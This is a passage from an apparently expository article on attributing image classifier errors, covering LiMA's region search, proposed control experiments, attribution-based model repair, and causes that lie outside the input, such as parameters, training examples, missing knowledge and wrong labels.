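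In the earlier image with regions C, D and E, by contrast, the error needs C and D together, so removing either one prevents it. Hiding D raises the true-class score from 0.15 to 0.65, and hiding C instead raises it to 0.55. No region is hidden in both corrections. Searching on the true-class score ranks the regions C, E, D and leaves D dark, which makes D look like the only cause.

A common test of causation is whether the outcome would have occurred without the suspected cause. C and D each pass. D1 and D2 each fail because either background patch can sustain the error alone, so only the pair passes. The test is therefore sound for sets of regions, but it can reject every member of a redundant group when each is tested alone. A map that colours each region separately can't show the difference between these two images.

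LiMA's results suggest that multiple corrections are common enough to matter. For some photos, dividing the image into superpixels led to a selection of a completely different size than dividing it into Segment Anything's segments. Chen and colleagues treat this as a question of which division suits the model better, but it also means that the apparent cause depends on how the image is divided.

They also mention an older method by Shitole and colleagues. It uses beam search, which keeps several promising selections at each step instead of one, to look for small sets of regions that preserve at least 90% of the full image's confidence. That threshold would not work for the true class when the model is wrong. In the constructed photo, it would be only 0.18, and the head, wing and D1 together reach 0.2 while the model still predicts the wrong class. A beam search that required each selection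 to correct the prediction would be more useful, since it could list several selections and show which hidden regions they share.

### Controls that could separate these explanations

Four controls would address most of these objections:

| Control | Result that would support a causal reading | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| Search for an unrelated class | Its peak stays far below the true class's peak | One more search, 1,660 queries for LiMA |
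| Change the baseline | The correction survives most other fillers | About 50 queries per filler |
| Use realistic content | Most replacement backgrounds correct the prediction | One query per replacement |
| Plant a known cause | The search singles out the planted region | Training a new model |

Chen and colleagues report none of them for LiMA. All of LiMA's tests fill hidden regions with zeros, as the 2024 method did.

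The unrelated class should be absent from the photo and start with about the same score as the true class, which is often one of the top guesses even when the model is wrong. If the search can raise the scores of such classes almost as high, then reaching the true class is weak evidence about the image. This control directly tests whether the label steers the search.

Changing the baseline doesn't require a new search, because the existing ranking can be reused. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, notes that scattered removal can confuse a model more than orderly removal, because the pattern of holes itself adds information. So for a fair comparison, a random selection should be about as compact as the one it is compared with. The textbook also notes that researchers don't agree on the best way to erase information from an image.

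Realistic replacements come closest to the question people usually have in mind. Instead of blacking out the background, we could insert backgrounds from many other photos and average the results. Sarpong and Commey describe the general form of this average:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}_{x'}\big[f_t(x_S,\, x'_{V \setminus S})\big]$$

Here $x_S$ is the visible part of the original photo and $x'_{V \setminus S}$ is the rest of the image, taken from a randomly drawn photo. If the model recognises the bird in front of most other backgrounds, the original background was probably responsible. If only black pixels correct the prediction, the correction may be an artefact of masking.

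The reverse experiment would be even more convincing. This would mean placing the suspected background behind birds that the model normally classifies correctly and checking whether the model then makes the same mistake. Both experiments have a weakness, because cutting and pasting leaves visible edges and can create unlikely scenes, such as a seabird in a forest.

### Planting a known cause

The other controls test whether a correction is robust, while planting a fault lets researchers know in advance which region causes the error. Medical images offer a natural example to copy. Carter and colleagues cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied on rulers in the photos, which were there because dermatologists already suspected cancer.

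A researcher could create a similar shortcut on purpose by adding a small stamp to the training photos of one bird species. After training, the researcher adds the stamp to test photos of other species and keeps those that the model gets right without the stamp and wrong with it. The researcher then knows that the stamp caused these errors and can test whether an attribution method finds it.

The scoring has to be strict enough that a random ranking rarely passes. If a search selects 12 of 49 regions and leaves the other 37 dark, a random ranking would leave a stamp in the dark part 76% of the time, which would count as finding the cause under the 2024 paper's interpretation. A better test is to have the method pick a single region as the suspected cause, such as the one at which the wrong class regains the lead. A random guess would be right about 2% of the time.

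One stamp would also be too easy a test, since simple occlusion could find it. Two identical stamps in opposite corners, either of which triggers the error, would reproduce the redundancy of D1 and D2. Hiding one region at a time should miss both stamps, while LiMA should place both late in its ranking. This would test the proposed explanation for LiMA's advantage much more directly than average scores on errors whose cause is unknown. The same photos could also be shown to a second model that never learned the shortcut, and a sound method should not attribute that model's errors to the stamps.

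Planted faults would also allow a fair test with human users, because finding one is a task with a correct answer. In the LiMA paper, Chen and colleagues argue that objective measures, not people, should judge attribution maps, which makes sense if the alternative is asking people which map looks right. In a test with planted faults, one group would see the photos, predictions and maps, and another only the photos and predictions. If the first group found the stamp no more often than the second, the maps would be of little use for debugging, however high their Insertion scores.

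Neither the LiMA paper nor *Where Not to Learn* includes a planted fault or a user study, so the evidence on LiMA still has no case where the researchers knew the cause of an error beforehand.

### Repairing a model with attributions

If attribution finds the evidence behind a model's mistakes, then training the model to avoid that evidence should reduce them. *Where Not to Learn* tests a version of this idea. Chen and colleagues take photos in which a mask marks the object, rank the regions with LiMA during training, and penalise the model if highly ranked regions lie outside the object. They add two terms to the usual loss. Let $v_r$ be the region at rank $r$, and let $o_r$ be 1 if it lies mostly outside the object and 0 otherwise:

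$$L_{\text{dev}} = o_1\,F(\{v_1\}), \qquad L_{\text{red}} = \sum_{r=2}^{k} o_r\,\max\big(0,\ F(S_r) - F(S_{r-1})\big)$$

The first term weakens the model's response to a top-ranked background region. The second limits how much later background regions can add to the prediction. The method applies both terms at every tenth training step, and only to photos that the model classifies correctly with a confidence above 0.75, so it never traces a wrong prediction to input regions. The aim is to prevent mistakes on other photos by targeting correct predictions that rest on the wrong evidence.

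Accuracy improved over ordinary fine-tuning in all six settings. But the method also receives object masks, which ordinary fine-tuning does not. Chen and colleagues sensibly added two controls that use the same masks without any attribution. One randomly removes the background during training, and the other, Mixed-Rand, replaces it with the background of another photo. These are the average accuracies over three training runs:

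| Data and model | Fine-tuning | Background removal | Mixed-Rand | Attribution losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency-Bench, CLIP | 61.6% | 64.4% | 64.8% | 65.4% |
| Saliency-Bench, ViT | 53.8% | 57.5% | 58.8% | 58.1% |
| Saliency-Bench, ResNet-101 | 41.2% | 56.3% | 55.9% | 55.9% |
| ImageNet-S, CLIP | 79.1% | 80.1% | 80.6% | 79.8% |
| ImageNet-S, ViT | 79.1% | 76.9% | 74.9% | 79.4% |
| ImageNet-S, ResNet-101 | 70.3% | 70.8% | 69.1% | 73.1% |

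The attribution losses give the best result in three of the six settings. They improve on fine-tuning by an average of 4.5 percentage points, but background removal alone achieves 3.5. The largest improvement, almost 15 points for ResNet-101 on Saliency-Bench, requires no attribution. The clearest evidence for the attribution losses is in the last two rows, where they beat both controls by more than two points.

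Accuracy also changed without a matching change in attribution. For CLIP on Saliency-Bench, accuracy rose by almost four points, but the share of images whose top-ranked region overlapped the object barely changed. It went from 45.7% to 47.3% with LiMA, from 24.0% to 25.3% with RISE, and from 33.5% to 32.9% with a gradient method. It is hard to explain the gain in accuracy by such a small shift in evidence.

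A second experiment, on an AI agent that operates a phone by tapping the screen, had a similar result. Rewarding successful taps, without using attribution, raised the success rate from 84.6% under ordinary fine-tuning to 87.7%, while the overlap between the attributed region and the correct button fell from 81.5% to 76.9%. Training with the attribution losses raised the success rate to 89.2% and also increased the overlap. These percentages match a test set of 65 tasks, so the gain over ordinary fine-tuning is three more successful taps in a single training run. Chen and colleagues describe the experiment as preliminary.

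They also caution that overlap with the object does not establish that the model relies on it. A successful repair shows that a model can perform as well or better with less support from the background. But retraining changes the whole network, and the improvement can come from the masks, from practice on partly hidden images or from the extra constraint on training. A successful repair therefore does not identify the region that caused the original model's error on a particular photo. A failed repair would not rule out the background either, because the model might switch to another region that carries the same misleading information.

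Researchers could test the link between repair and failure attribution more specifically by running LiMA on the original model's errors and separating those it attributes to the background from the rest. They could then train the model to rely less on backgrounds and count how many errors in each group disappear. If the attributions are right, the first group should shrink more than the second, and more than it would if a random ranking had been used to form the groups.

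## Errors whose cause is not a region of the input

In the constructed bird photo, a perfect ranking separates the two background patches from the bird, and hiding those patches corrects the prediction. But a model that had learned to ignore backgrounds would classify the photo correctly even with those patches visible. The ranking shows which patches triggered the error, but not why this model responds to them that way.

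Some errors are not caused by a particular region of the input. A photo may lack the evidence the model needs, or the model may use the right region and still make a wrong prediction. A good attribution map then often just highlights the main object, as it would for a correct prediction.

### Faults in the parameters

Levin, Shu and colleagues (2022), in *Where do Models go Wrong?*, looked for the source of an error in the network's parameters instead of its input. Their method, parameter-space saliency, measures how strongly each parameter affects the loss $L$, the quantity that training minimises. They average the results over each convolutional filter, a small set of weights that detects one kind of pattern:

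$$s_k(x,y) = \frac{1}{|\alpha_k|}\sum_{i \in \alpha_k}\left|\frac{\partial L(x,y)}{\partial \theta_i}\right|, \qquad \hat{s}_k(x,y) = \frac{s_k(x,y) - \mu_k}{\sigma_k}$$

Here $x$ is the image, $y$ its label, and $\alpha_k$ the set of parameters $\theta_i$ in filter $k$. Some filters have high values on almost every image, so the second step subtracts the filter's average over the validation images, $\mu_k$, and divides by its standard deviation, $\sigma_k$. A high final score means the loss is unusually sensitive to this filter on this image.

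They first switched off the highest-scoring filters of a ResNet-50 on the ImageNet photos it misclassified. Without the top 100, confidence in the wrong class fell by up to 30%, compared with about 7% for random filters. But this rarely restored the right answer. At best, switching off about 30 filters corrected 12% of the photos.

In their second test, Levin and colleagues tried to correct a single misclassified photo by taking one training step on it, changing only selected filters. They then checked whether the step also corrected the ten misclassified photos in ImageNet-v2, a separate collection, whose filter scores were most similar to those of the first photo. Updating the 150 highest-scoring filters, about 0.6% of the total, corrected the original photo as often as updating the whole network did. It also corrected more of the similar errors than updating random or low-scoring filters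 did.

This supports the idea that such errors share a weakness in the network. It is weaker evidence that the selected filters are at fault, since a training step can also compensate for a fault elsewhere. The similar errors also mostly involved the same two classes, such as two breeds of white dog, so a step towards one breed should help on other photos of that breed, whatever the original fault was.

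A region map would probably highlight the dog in all these photos. In one group, the network confused beagles with basset hounds in photos that hid the legs or showed the dog from above. Leg length is a major difference between the breeds, but a ranking of regions can't highlight legs that aren't visible.

To map the filters back to the image, Levin and colleagues multiply the scores of a chosen set of filters $F$ by 100, which gives a boosted profile $s'_F$. They then find the pixels that most affect the cosine distance $D$ between the actual and boosted profiles:

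$$M_F = \big|\nabla_x D(\hat{s}(x,y),\, s'_F)\big|$$

In a photo of a great white shark that the network called a killer whale, this map highlighted a seal and a boat. Hiding them corrected the prediction:

| Hidden area | Great white shark | Killer whale |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.1% | 78.4% |
| Seal | 11.8% | 53.5% |
| Seal and boat | 43.9% | 24.2% |
| Seal, boat and less salient areas | 58.7% | 12.9% |

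In the reverse experiment, they pasted the highlighted area into 40 other shark photos. The predicted probability of "killer whale" rose in 39 of them, but only by 3.75% on average, so the area's effect depends heavily on the rest of the photo. ImageNet's killer whale photos often contain man-made structures that look like the boat, which suggests the network learned the association from its training data.

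### Faults in the training examples

Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, trace a prediction to regions of the training images. They first compare how a training example $z$ and a test example $z_\star$ would change the parameters:

$$S(z, z_\star) = \cos\big(\nabla_\theta L(z),\ \nabla_\theta L(z_\star)\big)$$

If $S$ is negative, a small training step that reduces the loss on $z$ should increase it on $z_\star$, so training on $z$ harms this prediction. The gradient of $S$ with respect to the training image's pixels shows which parts of that image affect $S$.

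In one example, a ResNet-18 classified a sheep as a dog. The two most harmful training images were a dalmatian that resembled the sheep and a photo containing both a dog and a sheep. In the second photo, the map highlighted the dog. An ordinary region map could show which part of the test sheep looked like a dog, but not which training images the model had learned that resemblance from.

In their second example, Bacha and George created the cause of the errors themselves by adding a red square to the training photos of sheep but not to those of cows. The model learned to use the square to identify sheep, and then often classified sheep without it as cows. On one such error, Grad-CAM mainly highlighted the sheep. It could not have highlighted the square, because the test photo didn't contain one, though it did highlight the square in a training photo. Hiding regions of the test photo can't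 correct this kind of error for the right reason either, since the model is responding to the square's absence.

A broader check of the maps used 1,000 pairs of CIFAR-10 images, with only a fifth of the pixels kept in one image of each pair. After one training step on that image, the loss on the other fell by 0.08 on average when the highest-ranked pixels were kept, and rose by 0.08 when random ones were kept. But the check included only images that helped the test prediction, so it doesn't cover the harmful images that explain errors. It also measures the effect of one extra training step, which may differ from the effect an image had during the original training.

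Yao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Latent Influence*, applied a similar idea to vision-language models, which answer questions about images or describe them. Their method, MOSAIC, uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a model's internal signals as a small number of active features. It estimates the influence of training example $i$ on a test prediction and divides it among the features:

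$$I_i = -g_\star^\top C^{-1} g_i, \qquad A_{itj} = -r_{itj}\,\frac{\partial\,(g_\star^\top C^{-1} g_i)}{\partial r_{itj}}$$

The vectors $g_\star$ and $g_i$ are the loss gradients for the test and training examples, and $C$ approximates the curvature of the loss. The value $r_{itj}$ is the activation of feature $j$ at image patch or word $t$ in training example $i$, so $A_{itj}$ shows how much of the influence passes through that feature at that place.

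The features clearly affect the model's answers. On GQA, a collection of questions about photos, removing the 256 most influential features changed 38.3% of a Gemma model's answers, compared with 8.3% when the most active features were removed. There is much less evidence on errors. Yao and colleagues compare one wrong answer with one right answer, and the influential training examples for the wrong one centred on conspicuous objects associated with that answer. They caution that their estimates only approximate the effect of retraining the model without a given example.

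### Failing to see and failing to know

Some questions about an image require a fact that the image doesn't contain. *Failing to See or Failing to Know?* (Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues, July 2026) gives two examples of wrong answers to such questions. In the first, a model said a palace in Shenyang was in Beijing because it mistook the building for the Forbidden City. In the second, a model recognised a moth as a pale tussock, which lives in Europe and Asia, but said it was native to the East Coast of North America. A region map for the second answer would probably highlight the moth, but the error was about where the species lives, which the photo doesn't show.

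Vo and colleagues tested four open vision-language models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. The questions concerned famous people, landmarks, logos and paintings (PopVQA) or plants and animals (iNaturalist). The researchers removed every question that any of the models could answer from a blank image, then sorted the answers with a series of tests:

| Label | Test result | Share on iNaturalist | Share on PopVQA |
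|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown entity | The model doesn't recognise the subject | 6–26% | 9–23% |
| Unrecallable fact | Its answer is wrong, but correct once the question names the subject | 13–21% | 14–21% |
| Unknown fact | Its answer is wrong even then | 51–64% | 37–38% |
| Success | Its answer is correct | At most 21% | At most 35% |

A model counted as recognising the subject only if it accepted the right name and rejected three wrong ones, which random yes-or-no guessing would achieve about 6% of the time. The fifth label, visual-evidence failure, covers images that the researchers blurred or otherwise degraded until the model no longer recognised the subject. The shares exclude these failures because they are artificial.

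On both collections, unknown facts were usually the most common type of failure. But the labels describe how a model responds to particular tests, and Vo and colleagues caution against treating them as established causes. For example, a model might recognise the moth well enough to pass the name test but not well enough to recall where it lives.

They also trained small classifiers, or probes, to predict the labels from a model's internal signals before it answered. The scores below measure how well the probes rank cases, with 100 as the maximum:

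| Decision | Best probe | Random guessing, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model recognise the subject? | 86.7 | 74.5 |
| Is the image degraded or the subject unknown? | 97.0 | 31.4 |
| Is the answer correct once the model recognises the subject? | 62.7 | 29.6 |
| Is the fact unknown or unrecallable? | 53.5 | 49.8 |

The random scores for the second and fourth decisions may be swapped. On this measure, random guessing should score about the percentage of positive cases. The researchers balanced the two groups in the second decision, which implies a score near 50. In the fourth, unrecallable facts make up only about 17% to 36% of the cases. If the scores are swapped, the fourth probe is better than the "weak signal" the paper describes.

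Using the predicted label to choose a remedy, such as naming the subject or supplying facts, raised accuracy by 31 to 39 percentage points. Much of this gain came from GPT-5 supplying facts that the model lacked. Giving the same help on every question might also have raised accuracy, so the gain doesn't establish that the predicted labels were right.

### Mistakes in a later step

A model can also fail after finding the right evidence. In *Seeing but Not Believing*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) used photos in which people had marked the region that answers a question. The deeper layers of several vision-language models attended much more to these regions than to the rest of the image, even when the model's answer was wrong. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) describes a similar failure in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. When asked to count details in pictures that contradict common knowledge, such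 as those of three-legged animals, the model attended to the right details but often gave the wrong number. The paper attributes these errors to memorised knowledge.

A model can attend to a region without extracting the information it needs. Changing the input can also help with such errors. Liu and colleagues highlighted the regions that the deep layers attended to and ran the models again, which consistently improved accuracy. So even when changing a region corrects an error, the fault may be in how the model uses that region.

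Language models' mistakes in mathematics are even harder to trace. In their contrastive study of wrong tokens, Tan and colleagues used input attribution, then attribution graphs, which trace the preference for the wrong token through the model's layers. Each node is the model's internal state at one token and layer, and each edge shows how much one state contributes to another. In one instruction-following failure, the relevant input tokens correctly reduced the preference for the wrong token, but contributions in later layers outweighed them.

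On the MATH benchmark, a substantial share of the failures stayed unexplained after this second step. Tan and colleagues attribute this to the graphs' resolution. Each node adds up all the components of an internal state, whereas arithmetic errors may require tracing individual neurons. In one case, the model had written $1.0175^{20} \approx 1.4$ and gave the next digit as 0 instead of 1, since the correct value is about 1.415. An input map could highlight 1.0175 and 20, but the mistake lies in the calculation.

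In the graph for another MATH error, the preference for the wrong token came mostly from internal biases, especially the marker at the start of the text, and hardly at all from the written reasoning. Even if masking input tokens stops the model from predicting such a token, it may not explain why the model preferred it.

### Wrong labels

Some correct predictions are counted as errors because the label is wrong. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled ImageNet's validation photos and found that about 12% of the original labels were incorrect. A third of the photos showed objects from more than one class, and 3.8% showed none from any class. One photo labelled as a Saharan horned viper showed a sidewinder, which looks almost the same to non-experts. The annotators confirmed this by tracing the photo to a wildlife biologist in Utah. A region map would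 highlight the snake for either species, so it would not reveal the wrong label.

Mislabeled photos can make up a larger share of a classifier's apparent errors than of the dataset. Suppose 12% of photos are mislabeled, and the classifier disagrees with the labels on 20% of all photos, including half of the mislabeled ones. The mislabeled photos would then account for 6 of the 20 percentage points, or 30% of the apparent errors.

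Poor labels also make a successful region search misleading. Levin and colleagues include a photo labelled "passenger car" that the network classified as "locomotive", which they consider the better label. Hiding the 5% of pixels that their map ranked highest made the network predict "passenger car". By the usual measure this is a correction, although the new answer is worse.

Hao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Know When They Do Not Know*, suggest flagging a label as suspect if two models both confidently predict something else. They first calibrate the models, adjusting their confidence to match their accuracy. On ImageNet photos not used for the adjustment, this reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 26% to 3%. The method works best if the two models make independent mistakes. Models that learned the same false association could agree on a wrong answer,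 so a person still needs to look at the photo.

### When to stop looking in the input

Failing to find a region that can be changed to correct the prediction is weak evidence that the cause lies outside the input, because a greedy search can miss such a region. A better test is to show the model the same object on other backgrounds. If it still predicts the wrong class, the original background isn't necessary for the error. If people can easily recognise the object in the same images, the model's parameters and training data become more likely causes.

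Checking other photos of the same class also helps. An error that depends on one unusual background should be rare in those photos. If the model confuses the same two classes in most settings, another attribution map of a single photo will probably add little. For factual questions, the quickest test is to name the subject in the question. If the answer is still wrong, the model probably lacks the fact, and no region of the image can supply it.

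Direct evidence of another cause is more convincing than repeated failure to find a responsible region. In the red-square example, researchers could add the square to a misclassified sheep photo and see whether the answer changes. They could then retrain the model on data without the squares and see whether the error disappears. Retraining takes far more compute than a region search, but it tests the suspected training data directly.

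How far to look for the cause of an error also depends on the purpose. Hiding the seal and the boat is enough to correct the prediction for the shark photo. Preventing the same mistake in new photos would probably require changing what the network learned about killer whales.
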